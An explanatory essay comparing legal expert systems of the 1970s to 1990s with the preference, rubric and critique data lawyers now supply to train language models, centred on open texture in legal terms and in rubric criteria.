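# What legal expert systems teach about collecting professional judgment to train AI models

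## Legal expert systems and the expert data that trains models today

A legal expert system is a program that answers legal questions by applying rules or cases taken from statutes, precedents or experts. Researchers built these programs from the 1970s to the 1990s, which meant writing down knowledge that lawyers mostly carry in their heads in a form a computer could run. Artificial intelligence developers today instead ask lawyers, doctors and other professionals which of two answers is better, what a good answer must contain, or what is wrong with a given answer. They use the replies to train and test language models, the programs behind chatbots.

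Building legal expert systems and training language models on expert data both depend on elicitation, meaning any procedure for recording an expert's knowledge or judgment. An expert system had only the law that somebody had put into it, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal of law from ordinary text before any lawyer looks at its work. Lawyers now contribute less by supplying the law than by guiding how the model uses it.

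### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

In *Legal Expert Systems*, the computer scientist James Popple (1990) defined a legal expert system as one whose answers resemble those a lawyer might give. This definition excludes search tools, which find documents and leave the analysis to the reader. It also excludes "judgment machines", which would decide a case as a judge does. According to Popple, nobody had built one for any substantial area of law.

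An expert system usually has two main parts, which *Guide to Expert System Building Tools for Microcomputers* (Dabrowski and Fong, 1991) describes for US government managers. The rule base is the set of if-then rules that the system applies. Dabrowski and Fong use the wider term "knowledge base", since some systems store knowledge in other forms too. The inference engine is the software that compares those rules with the facts of a case and draws conclusions. Developers keep the two parts separate so that somebody can correct a rule without changing the software that runs it.

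An invented case shows the mechanism. A small software supplier with a yearly revenue of £2 million receives a draft contract containing an indemnity clause, which is a promise to compensate the other side for certain losses. Under this one the supplier must cover any loss the customer suffers in connection with the software, up to £5 million. The supplier's insurance does not extend to promises of this kind. The rule base holds three rules:

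1. IF the supplier's exposure is excessive AND insurance does not cover it, THEN advise the supplier to negotiate an affordable limit.
2. IF the supplier must pay the customer's losses AND the clause names no maximum, THEN the exposure is excessive.
3. IF the supplier must pay the customer's losses AND the maximum is higher than the supplier's yearly revenue, THEN the exposure is excessive.

Many systems run such rules by backward chaining, in which the engine starts from a possible conclusion and works back to the facts that would support it. Here it starts with Rule 1, which depends on whether the exposure is excessive. Nobody has entered that as a fact, so the engine looks for rules that could establish it and finds Rules 2 and 3. It tries Rule 2 first and prompts the user to say whether the clause names a maximum. It does, so Rule 2 fails. Under Rule 3 the engine compares £5 million with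 £2 million, finds the condition satisfied, and records that the exposure is excessive. It then returns to Rule 1, prompts the user about insurance, and prints the advice because there is none. (Forward chaining starts from the known facts and derives whatever follows from them.) If the supplier wants to know why, the program can display Rules 3 and 1 with the facts that triggered them.

Rule 3 treats "excessive" as "more than a year's revenue". No lawyer thinks the word means that, but somebody chose the comparison because a computer can make it.

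In a real project, a knowledge engineer usually questions the experts and turns their answers into rules. Dabrowski and Fong describe a cycle in which the engineer interviews an expert, models how the expert solves the problem, encodes the model, lets the expert test the result, and then returns for more interviews. The interviews can run over many months, and Dabrowski and Fong warn that interviewing can become the bottleneck of the whole project. For smaller systems, they suggest that the expert might write the rules directly, since an engineer who does not understand the subject has to learn a good part of it first.

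Some legal expert systems took their rules from statutes rather than from people. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) described this as the one important difference between their work and a classical expert system, whose knowledge must be "elicited from the subconscious of an expert". They found the elicitation problem almost entirely absent because legislation is already written down. A program built from a statute is therefore good evidence about how well rules capture legal language, but rather poor evidence about what happens when one person tries to extract another's expertise. The history of legal expert systems includes both kinds of program, and they are easy to confuse.

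Reasoning from precedent needed yet another method. Popple argued that lawyers compare past decisions with the present case rather than look for a rule to apply. They argue that the cases that help their client have no legally significant differences from the present one, and look for such differences in the cases that hurt. Case-based systems imitate this. FINDER, an example Popple describes, dealt with who owns an object that one person has found and another claims. Experts picked the leading cases and the attributes that mattered in them. The program then weighted each attribute by how much it varied across those cases, found the precedent closest to the new facts, and listed the differences. It also retrieved the closest precedent with the opposite result, to show the user what the other side would cite.

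### Seven systems, 1977 to 1995

The idea is older than the programs. Rissland, Ashley and Loui, in *AI and Law*, cite a 1970 law review article by Buchanan and Headrick on modelling legal reasoning, and before that Layman Allen's proposals to use logic in drafting legal documents. These are the systems that come up most in what follows:

- TAXMAN (1977): L. Thorne McCarty's program treated questions of corporate tax law as theorems to prove.
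- LDS (1980): at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Waterman and Peterson, in *Rule-Based Models of Legal Expertise*, modelled how an expert in product liability law handles claims.
- The British Nationality Act program (written in 1983, published in 1986): Sergot and colleagues turned a citizenship statute into rules in the programming language Prolog.
- HYPO (first reported in 1984, complete in 1988): Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley's program argued both sides of trade secrets disputes from precedents.
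- The Latent Damage System (1988): Phillip Capper and Richard Susskind published, as two floppy disks and a book, a program on the law of damage that comes to light late.
- SHYSTER (1993): Popple's doctoral thesis, *SHYSTER*, presented a case-based system and tested it in four areas of law.
- Split-Up (1995): Zeleznikow, in *The split-up system*, combined rules with neural networks to advise on dividing property after an Australian divorce.

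In *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers* (Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, 2012), Ashley placed a 1989 paper in the "heyday" of legal expert systems. The wider effort then stalled, and it is open to dispute whether the cause was the nature of law or practical matters such as demand, money and upkeep. Still, Rissland and colleagues report that by the mid-1990s the techniques were mature enough for working systems in government agencies, especially in the Netherlands and Australia.

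### What experts supply to developers now

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer runs the model on a task, measures how the output compares with what is wanted, and adjusts the weights slightly to make better outputs more likely, repeating this many thousands of times. In the simplest version, an expert writes good answers and the model learns to imitate them.

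A computer can check some work automatically, such as code, by running tests. Most legal advice cannot be checked this way, and the outcome of a case is a poor substitute because a good brief can lose on bad facts. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferences and rubrics are the two dominant forms of feedback for training models after their initial training on text when automatic checks are unavailable. Written critiques are another form. *JudgmentBench* is also a public dataset of 1,530 preference judgments and 1,539 rubric scores from practising attorneys on 30 legal tasks, including revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour.

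The software supplier's problem is similar enough to reuse here. Suppose the supplier asks a language model whether to sign, and the model produces two answers. Answer A points out that the £5 million limit exceeds the company's annual revenue and offers replacement wording with a limit of twelve months' fees. Answer B also mentions that the limit exceeds annual revenue, but calls the clause normal for the industry and cites a nonexistent court decision in support.

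#### A preference pair

Preference data record which of two outputs an expert judged better. When a lawyer reads two answers to the supplier's question and picks one, the record contains the question, both answers and the lawyer's choice. It does not include a reason, and the lawyer can choose without being able to give one.

To train on such choices a developer has to turn them into numbers. The common tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparison. It assigns each answer a latent quality score, u, "latent" because nobody observes it directly, and ties the scores to the chance that an expert prefers one answer to the other:

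P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

If uA is 1.5 and uB is 0.5, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of choosing Answer A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73, because only the difference matters, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another score. The formula can also be used to estimate the difference from lawyers' choices. If 73 out of 100 lawyers chose Answer A, the best estimate of the difference is about 1.

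Nobody can collect a hundred lawyers' votes on every answer a model might write, so developers train a reward model on expert judgments to score outputs, and then train another model to score well. The reward model takes in a question and an answer and outputs a value for u. At first the values are close to useless. For each recorded pair, the developer computes the probability that the current scores give to the expert's choice and uses its negative logarithm as a penalty. With the scores above, the lawyer's choice of A had a probability of 0.73, so the penalty is 0.31. Had the lawyer chosen B, the probability would have been 0.27 and the penalty 1.31, and training would have made a much larger change to the two scores, moving them towards each other. After enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no lawyer has seen.

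The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Yang and colleagues describe both methods as standard.

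#### A rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or a program uses to score an output. Before seeing any answer, the lawyer decides and writes down what good advice to this supplier would include and what would spoil it.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the limit exceeds a year's revenue | +5 | met | met |
| Says that the clause covers losses the customer caused | +3 | not met | not met |
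| Offers replacement wording | +2 | met | not met |
| Cites a court decision that does not exist | −4 | not met | met |

The reward is the weighted sum of the criteria met, divided by the maximum positive points:

Rubric reward = (sum of the points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

The positive points add up to 10. Answer A earns 5 + 2 = 7 points and a reward of 0.7. Answer B earns 5 − 4 = 1 point and a reward of 0.1. An answer meets a negative criterion when it commits the fault described. An answer that only cited the imaginary decision would therefore get −0.4, which a developer may raise to zero.

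Unlike the bare preference, this shows that Answer A fell short by never mentioning losses that the customer caused. But no criterion covers Answer B's soothing remark that the clause is normal for the industry, so Answer B isn't penalized for it.

Real rubrics follow the same pattern but are longer. Those in *JudgmentBench* come from BigLaw Bench, a private set of tasks owned by the legal AI company Harvey. They award points for elements of structure, style and substance, and deduct points for faults such as fabrications and irrelevant material. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, and other legal experts reviewed them.

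A lawyer can apply a rubric by hand, but training requires far more scores than lawyers have time to give. Developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that applies a rubric or chooses between outputs in place of a human. Yang and colleagues observe that although rubrics are expensive to write, people often assume they will be easy to automate afterwards. If that assumption is right, an expert is needed only once per task, to write the rubric, and the LLM judge can do the scoring.

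#### A critique

A critique is an expert's written account of what is wrong or right in an output, often with a correction. The lawyer might write of Answer B: "I can't find this case and I doubt it exists. I also wouldn't call the clause normal for a supplier this size. As drafted, you would be paying for the customer's own mistakes. Ask for a limit of twelve months' fees and an exclusion for losses the customer causes."

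The lawyer's comments carry far more information than a mark beside A, but they are harder to use in a formula. One way to use them is to have the lawyer, or a model following the comments, rewrite Answer B. The developer can then fine-tune on the rewritten version as an example to imitate. The old and new versions also make a preference pair. Another way is to train a model to write its own critiques, which then help a person or an LLM judge to score further outputs.

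The forms of data also overlap in other ways. Yang and colleagues list projects that generate artificial preferences from rubrics, and others that learn to write rubrics from preferences. A model may therefore learn from data that is a step or two removed from anything a lawyer did.

### Executing a statement, generalising from examples

Most differences between expert systems and trained models arise because an expert system executes what the expert said, while a trained model generalises from examples of the expert's judgments.

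If the maximum in the supplier's contract were £1.9 million, just below a year's revenue, Rule 3 would fail and the program would give no advice, although a claim of that size would ruin the company just as surely. Dabrowski and Fong say that expert systems usually cannot handle problems outside the scope of their stored knowledge. A model trained on lawyers' judgments of similar contracts would very likely still warn the supplier, because it would treat £1.9 million much like £2.1 million. It would also produce fluent advice on a contract quite unlike any in its training data. That advice might be wrong, and no rule would visibly fail to show it.

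People also repair expert systems and fine-tuned models differently. When the expert system gives silly advice about £1.9 million, somebody can find Rule 3 and rewrite it. Sergot and colleagues counted this among the chief advantages of the method, because explicit rules are easy to read and modify, and the program can use them to explain its conclusions. They acknowledged, however, that once their own program had grown to hundreds of rules, even a minor change was not always easy. A fine-tuned model has no such rule to rewrite, but its developer can add examples, alter the rubric, train it again, and check whether its behaviour has changed.

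The contrast is imperfect, because some legal expert systems also learned from examples. Split-Up learned from data how some of its factors combine, and FINDER computed its own weights. Rubrics, in turn, resemble rule bases. An expert has to state in advance what counts, in words that anyone can inspect, and whatever the expert leaves out scores nothing. But the engine applies Rule 3 every time a supplier asks for advice, whereas a training rubric is used only beforehand, and the model that answers the supplier retains only the tendencies that the scores produced. If the old difficulties recur in the new methods, they seem most likely to appear in rubrics.

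The older programs faced three difficulties in particular. One was open texture. A term has open texture if even a careful definition cannot settle in advance how it applies to unforeseen cases. Sergot and colleagues met this problem in statutory phrases such as "sufficient knowledge of English", and in the supplier's case the word is "excessive". A lawyer could easily write a rubric that awards five points for warning about an excessive limit, but it is unclear what would settle whether the limit is excessive in a contract the lawyer never imagined, or whether the lawyer would agree with the result.

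Experts also have tacit knowledge, which shows in what they do but which they cannot fully state. Dabrowski and Fong told prospective developers that an expert system might not be possible if the expert could not clearly state the knowledge needed. The lawyer who picks Answer A does so without stating any knowledge. A model trained on that choice may learn the lawyer's tacit knowledge, or it may learn only something that tends to accompany it, such as the answer's length or confident tone.

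Experts also disagree. Of the hundred lawyers in the earlier example, 27 chose Answer B. If that answer contains an imaginary court decision, they presumably missed something. Without the decision, some of them may have had a point, since perhaps a small supplier with few customers should sign and keep this customer. Answer B would then be a defensible alternative, a conclusion that competent professionals accept as sound even though others reach a different one. A knowledge engineer could avoid this problem by interviewing a single expert, but a developer with a hundred votes has to deal with it. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the votes into a gap of about 1 between the two answers' scores, whatever the lawyers' reasons. That leaves open whether training should treat the 27 votes as mistakes, as a minority to outvote, or as support for a second answer that the model should be able to give.

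## Open texture: legal terms that no rule settles in advance

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced open texture in a 1945 paper about ordinary words, not legal ones. He imagined a creature that seemed to be a cat in every way and then grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it died. English speakers would not know whether to still call it a cat. A dictionary would not help, because its writers did not have such an animal in mind. They could add a clause about giant cats, but that would only cover a case somebody has already imagined.

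H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule covers cars and buses, but it is less clear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart's explanation was that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims are incomplete too. Whoever banned vehicles had decided that quiet in the park mattered more than the convenience of drivers, but had never weighed quiet against a child's fun with a toy, so someone has to do that when the case arises. Hart wrote that a legal term has "a core of settled meaning" and around it a "penumbra of debatable cases", and held that every legal rule has some penumbra.

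Hart also concluded that a rule cannot be applied in the penumbra by deduction, which is what an inference engine performs. Bench-Capon and Visser's *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems* recounts the resulting worry that expert systems may not suit law at all, because every rule has debatable cases and deduction fails in them.

Philosophers still argue over whether law has an open texture of its own, beyond that of the language in its rules. Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* opens with a quotation from someone who doubts that Hart was right to think it does. The answer makes little difference to someone writing a rule base, because the program gets stuck at the same word either way.

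### Vagueness, ambiguity and discretion

A term is vague when it is unclear where it stops applying along a known scale. For example, the British Nationality Act 1981 provides for a "newborn infant" found abandoned in the United Kingdom, but it is unclear at what age a baby stops being newborn. Parliament could fix this by setting a limit, such as 28 days. It could not fix open texture this way, because open texture arises from kinds of case that nobody has thought of yet.

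An ambiguous phrase has two or more meanings, and the reader has to pick one. If a by-law requires a licence "to sell alcohol and fireworks", a shop that sells only fireworks may or may not need one. Better drafting removes the doubt completely.

A statute can delegate discretion in clear words. Section 3(4) of the Nationality Act lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month time limit to six years in special circumstances if he thinks fit. He can normally choose either way without making a legal error. By contrast, an official who wrongly decides that a baby is not a newborn has made a mistake that a court can correct.

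Writers on AI and law often use "open texture" more loosely than Waismann did. Guitton and colleagues (2024) contrast a speed limit of 100 km/h, which they call a rule, with a law that drivers must drive safely, which they call an open-textured norm. A duty to drive safely is vague from the day it takes effect, before any unforeseen case arises. It also has open texture in Waismann's sense, because no list of unsafe manoeuvres could be complete. Even the speed limit is slightly open-textured if nobody has considered how it applies to a car on the back of a moving lorry. Most of the terms that troubled legal expert systems were like "drive safely", both vague and open-textured.

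### The British Nationality Act as a program

Sergot and colleagues chose the Nationality Act partly because it seemed to avoid many of these difficulties. It was fairly self-contained, and in the summer of 1983, some months after it came into force, it had no case law to complicate matters. It was also controversial because it created new classes of citizenship, and the group, based at Imperial College London, hoped that formal definitions might help clarify the controversy. They mainly wanted to find out whether Prolog was suitable for expressing and applying legislation.

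Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated the Act in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. Sadri covered about 50 of its 73 pages. The rest was mostly amendments to other Acts, repeals, offences, and decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion. The translation had about 500 rules, more than the group's small computers could hold. By December, a self-contained part of about 150 rules, on how people acquire citizenship, ran on a machine with 128 kilobytes of memory. The group estimated that 512 kilobytes would be enough for the whole Act, but moved on to other legislation without trying it.

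The rule for section 1(1) runs roughly like this:

IF a person was born in the United Kingdom AND the Act was in force on the date of birth AND a parent was at that time a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom, THEN the person became a British citizen on that date under section 1(1).

Some terms in the rule have their own rules, such as settlement, which section 50 defines. When the Act doesn't define a term, the program usually prompts the user with a question. In a printed demonstration, the user enters Peter's birth in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983 and some facts about his father, William. The program confirms that Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984.

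Getting the rules right took trial and error. The first version of section 1(1) concluded only that a person was a citizen, but section 1(3) turned out to depend on which subsection the person qualified under, so Sadri added the subsection to the conclusion. Later, every rule that mentioned a parent also needed a date, because section 47 allowed a child to become legitimate when the parents married, which meant that a man could become the child's legal father after the birth.

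One problem resembled Waismann's giant cat. Section 1(2) treats an abandoned newborn as the child of a citizen or settled parent unless somebody shows otherwise. Sergot and colleagues noticed that the parents might turn up later and prove to be neither. The conclusion that the child was a citizen would then have to be withdrawn, and the Act made no provision for this. The drafters had apparently not thought of the case, though their wording was not especially vague. Writing the rules exposed the gap, and when the group demonstrated the program in January 1984, Home Office officials who had worked on the Act remarked that such programs might help with drafting.

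The Act also uses phrases such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse" without defining them. Sergot and colleagues took the simplest course and assumed that such terms always applied. The program's answer then includes the assumption, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." A more ambitious option, which they knew of, was to collect rules of thumb from past cases that would reduce vague terms to concrete ones. Such rules might not cover every case, and the group deliberately left them out. Even the conditional answer was a simplification, because the Secretary of State could refuse naturalisation to an applicant who met every requirement, including good character.

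The group made fairly modest claims about the program. They never meant it to become a fully working system and tested it on only a limited number of real and imaginary people. They had only tried to apply written rules mechanically to individual cases, and they stressed that they had not addressed the "much more difficult" problem of simulating legal reasoning.

Sergot also co-wrote a follow-up paper that conceded more. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, called some of the earlier solutions ad hoc and allowed that the Nationality Act might be "atypically amenable" to the method. The team moved on to Supplementary Benefit, a British welfare payment whose legislation ran to some 600 pages. The clerks who assessed claims had no formal legal training. They interpreted the legislation using an official manual of about the same length.

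### Whether the program hands back the hard part

The argument from open texture against such programs has two premises and a conclusion:

1. However many rules a program has, they end in terms that no rule defines.
2. Applying those terms takes judgment.
3. A program that only makes deductions therefore returns the hard part of the problem to the user.

Bench-Capon, in *Open Texture and Argumentation*, illustrates open texture with an imaginary benefit, Heating Addition, which goes to pensioners whose normal residence is hard to heat. A program written from this rule would establish that Peter is a pensioner and lives at 23 Acacia Avenue, then prompt the user to say whether that house is hard to heat. If the user enters "yes", the program reports that Peter is entitled to the money. The user has had to answer the only difficult question.

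The first premise is true, since adding rules only moves the place where they stop. A programmer could try to avoid the problem by replacing "hard to heat" with something measurable, such as a heating bill above a certain amount. In 1985 Bench-Capon and Sergot rejected this kind of approximation because it imposes an interpretation that the courts may not share. The same objection applies to the software supplier's program, which had a rule defining "excessive" as more than a year's revenue. But government departments make such substitutions all the time. The benefits manual contained extensive official guidance on how to read the legislation, and the clerks followed it. So the objection to a sharp test is mostly that a programmer has no authority to adopt one. A department has some, although a court can overrule it.

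The second premise is too broad. It rarely takes judgment to establish that somebody was born in Leeds on 3 May 1983. Sergot and colleagues made a similar point before the objection was raised, noting that whether a person is a British citizen depends primarily on concrete matters such as the time and place of birth and the parents' status. Many cases depend only on such facts. For an office that handles thousands of routine applications, a program that decides those correctly would be worth having even if it were useless for all the others.

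This is a good reply, but it claims a bit too much. Even in Peter's case, the user had to tell the program not only dates and places but also whether William had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971, which is a question of law under a different statute. A question can also look purely factual when it isn't. In Bench-Capon's example, the courts might have held that any house with a resident over eighty counts as hard to heat, and a user who relied on common sense or a thermometer would then get the law wrong.

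The program also gives no warning when this happens. Bench-Capon and Visser point out that programs of this type treat terms like "aged over 65" and "good cause" alike, as conditions that the user has to confirm or deny. Two users with similar facts can answer differently, and the program will deduce opposite results with no sign that anything was in dispute.

How much the conclusion matters therefore depends on the user. An immigration lawyer who learns that the case now depends entirely on Peter's good character has saved some work and knows what to argue about. Peter himself probably doesn't know what counts as good character in law, and that may be what he wanted to find out. The argument shows that a program built only from statutory rules can't decide cases in the penumbra, but it doesn't rule out using such a program for cases in the core.

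### Leith's objection that there is no agreed core

Philip Leith started a doctorate on legal expert systems in a computer science department in about 1981, soon turned against them, and later moved to a law school. In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), he argued that clear legal rules are a fiction, even in the core cases. On his account, the sources of law support competing interpretations, and rules have exceptions that no text states. Judges have discretion, and much besides the rules affects what they decide. A program based on the written rules alone therefore rests on a mistake about what law is.

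Hart thought that legal terms have a settled core of meaning and an uncertain edge. In Leith's view, the core stays settled only as long as people are willing not to dispute it. An example that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller used against Hart in 1958 supports this view. Some townspeople want to put a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is not obvious that the ban on vehicles covers it. The doubt comes from the purpose of the rule, not from the meaning of "vehicle".

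Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, later blamed Hart's influence for lawyers' early enthusiasm for these systems. Lawyers who had learned to think of law as a body of rules were ready to believe in a program made of rules. Leith also complained that the Imperial College group confused "if … then" in logic with "if" in ordinary speech, which differs from it. This objection is weaker, because a rule base needs only a sense of "if" that produces the right conclusions from the facts. Leith also accused the group of using counterfactuals, conditions about what would have happened, to represent legal causation. But Sergot and colleagues treated the Act's counterfactual conditions, such as "would have done so but for his having died", as a separate and notoriously difficult problem.

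The quarrel was heated enough to reach *The Guardian*. *The Computer Journal*, which had published the 1986 paper, felt it had to distance itself from the paper. Leith admits that the tone may not have been measured enough. He says Sergot later wrote that he had been wrong on most or all counts.

The logic programmers had already given much of their answer in their 1986 article. They set out to apply rules, not to reproduce everything lawyers do with them. They compared their formalisation to a set of axioms, which nobody can prove correct and people can improve only by trial and error. On this view, the rule base states one reading of the Act, and anyone who disagrees with that reading can correct it. They also reported that the Act was less imprecise and ambiguous than they expected, and that it was usually easy to tell which interpretation the drafters intended.

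The last point is poor evidence against Leith. A student reading a new, unlitigated statute without legal help was unlikely to meet the readings that a determined barrister would come up with. The rest of the answer is better, though it includes the concession that the program contains an interpretation of the law and not simply the law. Leith's own position also seems overstated, since officials register births and pay pensions every day without disputes over what the law means. Leith could reply, perhaps rightly, that this is only a social habit, but a program can rely on that habit for as long as it lasts. For anyone who builds a legal expert system, this means that an easy case today can become a hard one once somebody has a reason to contest it.

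### Gardner's test for hard questions

A program that can handle only easy questions is more useful if it can identify them. *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program* (Gardner, 1983) describes a program designed to separate questions it had enough information to resolve from questions that competent lawyers could argue either way. The program dealt with contract formation by offer and acceptance, and its cases were like those in law school exams.

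Suppose a buyer writes, "Could you let me have a ton of salt for £200?", and the seller replies, "Accepted." They have a contract only if the buyer's message was an offer and not just an enquiry. In outline, the program would deal with this as follows:

1. It applies the legal rules until it comes to a term that they do not fully define, such as "offer".
2. It looks for common-sense knowledge that settles whether the term applies, for instance about what people usually mean by such a message.
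3. It compares the facts with stored examples, which in Gardner's program were typical patterns of facts, not actual precedents. It does this if it has no answer yet, and also to check an answer it already has.
4. If everything points the same way, the question is easy, and the program carries on with that answer. If nothing gives an answer, or the examples conflict with it or with each other, the question is hard. The program marks it as such and can follow up both possibilities.

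The buyer's message would probably count as hard, because it includes a price and a quantity, as an offer would, but is phrased as a question.

This was an advance on asking the user for a yes or no, because the program could report that the answer was open to argument. In a review of the book Gardner later published, Evens treated the ability to tell which problems a program can handle as one of the main complications in modelling legal reasoning. But the test is only as good as the stored knowledge. If nobody has entered an example that points the other way, a hard question will look easy. The program would treat the war memorial as an easy case unless somebody had thought of something like it, so the original problem remains. Bench-Capon and Visser also object that much of the essence of legal reasoning lies in resolving the hard cases, which a program that only identifies them doesn't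 do. Research on telling hard cases from easy ones has continued for decades. *Hardness of Case-Based Decisions* (2021) takes Gardner's distinction as a starting point for a formal theory of what makes a case hard.

### Rules for and against applying a term

In 1985, Bench-Capon and Sergot proposed putting the disagreement into the rule base. Bench-Capon explains that they first rejected two fashionable alternatives. One was the approximation already described, and the other was attaching numbers to vague terms, so that a house might be "0.7 hard to heat". They saw no sensible way to choose the numbers and thought their precision was spurious.

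They started instead from how such questions get settled in practice. Each side gives its reasons, and an adjudicator with the authority to decide chooses between them. The rule base should therefore contain reasons for applying the term and reasons for not applying it. For "hard to heat" these might be:

- IF the house has solid walls without insulation, THEN it is hard to heat.
- IF a resident is over eighty, THEN it is hard to heat.
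- IF the house has modern central heating, THEN it is not hard to heat.

Suppose Peter is 83 and has just had a new boiler installed. The second and third rules both apply, so the engine derives both "hard to heat" and "not hard to heat". This contradiction is intended, because each derivation is an argument that one side could make, and the user sees both. In the Nationality Act program, it would have been a fault.

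Allowing for open texture meant changing how programs treat rules. The Nationality Act program normally treated its rules as complete definitions, so if no rule showed that a term applied, the program concluded that it didn't. This leaves no room for open texture, because every unforeseen case becomes a "no". Bench-Capon and Visser describe a halfway position, which the researcher Uri Schild worked on, where the rules list some conditions under which a term applies and others under which it does not. If none of these conditions is met, the program gives no answer. Bench-Capon and Sergot went further and treated rules as reasons that other reasons can defeat.

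But in 1985 the user still had to choose the better argument. Bench-Capon and Sergot made it a future aim to represent in a computer what makes an argument persuasive. Henry Prakken later built in some principles that lawyers use when two laws conflict, which are to prefer the more specific law, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. A program can apply these automatically unless they favor different laws, as when a recent local by-law conflicts with an older national statute. They also help much less with Peter's house, where both arguments are about the same phrase in the same statute. Jaap Hage's solution was to record which reasons outweigh others, and to let users argue about that too.

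*Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge* argues that full automation would be unsound because the program could produce arguments only for interpretations that its writers anticipated. No method of weighing removes this limit. If Peter's house is hard to heat because a new tower block has put it in permanent shade, and no rule mentions shade, the program cannot produce an argument. The paper therefore proposes making the system interactive, so that the user can supply what is missing. This is sensible, but it again leaves part of the problem to the user.

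### Comparing cases in HYPO and CATO

HYPO, the trade secrets program that argued from precedents, described each case by its position on a set of scales, called dimensions, that favoured the plaintiff at one end and the defendant at the other. One dimension was the number of outsiders who had learned the secret. The more outsiders knew it, the weaker the owner's claim was.

In an invented example of the comparison, a pottery firm claims that a rival stole its secret glaze recipe. The two precedents also involve recipes.

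| | New case | *Alder* | *Birch* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who knew the recipe | 8 | 20 | 6 |
| Owner took precautions | no | yes | no |
| Rival hired an employee who knew the recipe | yes | yes | no |
| Winner | undecided | owner | rival |

The argument has three steps. First, the program cites a precedent for one side, here *Alder* for the pottery firm. In both cases, the rival hired an employee who knew the recipe. The owner in *Alder* won even though 20 outsiders knew the recipe, so the pottery firm should not lose just because eight outsiders knew its recipe.

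The program then generates the rival's response. It can distinguish *Alder*, which means pointing out a difference that weakens the comparison. Unlike the pottery firm, the owner in *Alder* took precautions. The program can also cite *Birch* as a counterexample, because the owner in that case also took no precautions and lost even though only six outsiders knew the recipe.

In the third step, the firm replies by distinguishing *Birch*, where the rival had not hired anyone who knew the recipe. It could also argue that the difference from *Alder* is unimportant.

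The direction of each dimension matters. The rival cannot distinguish *Alder* by pointing out that twenty outsiders knew the secret there and only eight in the new case, because that difference makes the firm's case stronger than the winning owner's. If 21 outsiders had known the firm's recipe, the rival could have used even that difference of one as a new argument. HYPO does not combine these comparisons into a score. It ranks precedents by how their dimensions match the new case, and it can leave two of them unranked relative to each other. *Alder* and *Birch* each share something with the new case that the other does not, so on this simplified description neither is the closer precedent.

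CATO, a later program by Ashley and Vincent Aleven, replaced dimensions with factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. Factors are easier to work with, and most later research adopted them, but they don't record degree. If the only factor is "outsiders knew the recipe", it is present in all three cases, and the firm can no longer argue that eight outsiders is better than twenty.

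Both programs can deal with a case that no rule covers, and their output looks more like legal argument than a yes or no does. Still, as Bench-Capon observes, they only present the arguments. The user has to judge which side would win in court. Someone also has to fill in the table. For example, if the firm kept the recipe in a locked drawer but left the key on top, a person must decide whether that counts as a precaution, and "precaution" has open texture too. The list of dimensions is also fixed, so the comparison would leave out a new kind of leak that nobody had thought of.

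Statistical programs such as FINDER avoided the stand-off between two arguments by design. Bench-Capon and Visser note that a statistical method gives one output for each set of inputs, perhaps with a confidence score. There may still be a good argument for the other side, but the program does not show it.

Later researchers tried to represent why a court prefers one argument to another. Their favourite example is *Pierson v Post*, an American case in which Pierson killed a fox that Post was chasing with horse and hounds. The court had to decide whether Post already possessed the fox. The majority held that possession of a wild animal required physically seizing it, because a looser test would make the law too unclear to apply. The minority would have found for Post, to encourage fox hunting, which they considered socially useful. The meaning of "possession" could not settle the case, and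 the judges disagreed about whether clear law or encouraging fox hunting mattered more.

By 2012 researchers could write a program that linked each argument to the purpose it served, ranked the purposes, and included arguments about the ranking, such as one citing *Pierson v Post* as a reason to put clarity first. Bench-Capon regards this as great progress since 1985, but does not claim that it explains what makes an argument persuasive. Such a program applies whatever answers to that question people have found and entered.

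## Open texture in rubrics and written principles

An expert who writes criteria for a language model faces the same problem as the people who wrote rule bases, because the criteria also depend on words that nobody has defined. Suppose the lawyer who wrote the rubric for the software supplier's question adds a three-point criterion, "explains the risk adequately". One answer warns that the £5 million limit is far above the company's yearly revenue and that the owner should think carefully before signing. Another adds that a single claim could bankrupt the company and that its insurer would pay nothing. The second answer meets the criterion, but whether the first does depends on how much the owner already knows about indemnities. The lawyer probably hadn't decided how much knowledge to assume when choosing the word "adequately".

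When Bench-Capon's benefit program reached such a word, it prompted the user for a yes or no, so the user could at least see that there was something to decide. An LLM judge outputs the yes or no itself, sometimes with a sentence of explanation, and thousands of these verdicts go into a training run or into a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Somebody could read the explanations, but developers use LLM judges to avoid that work.

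Someone writing a rubric has one advantage over someone writing a rule base. Rule 3, which treated exposure above a year's revenue as excessive, had to apply to every contract that anyone might bring. A rubric for the supplier's question applies to one contract, which the lawyer has already read. The lawyer can still be surprised by an answer, but not by the facts. Principles meant to govern a model in every conversation must, like Rule 3, apply to situations their writers haven't seen.

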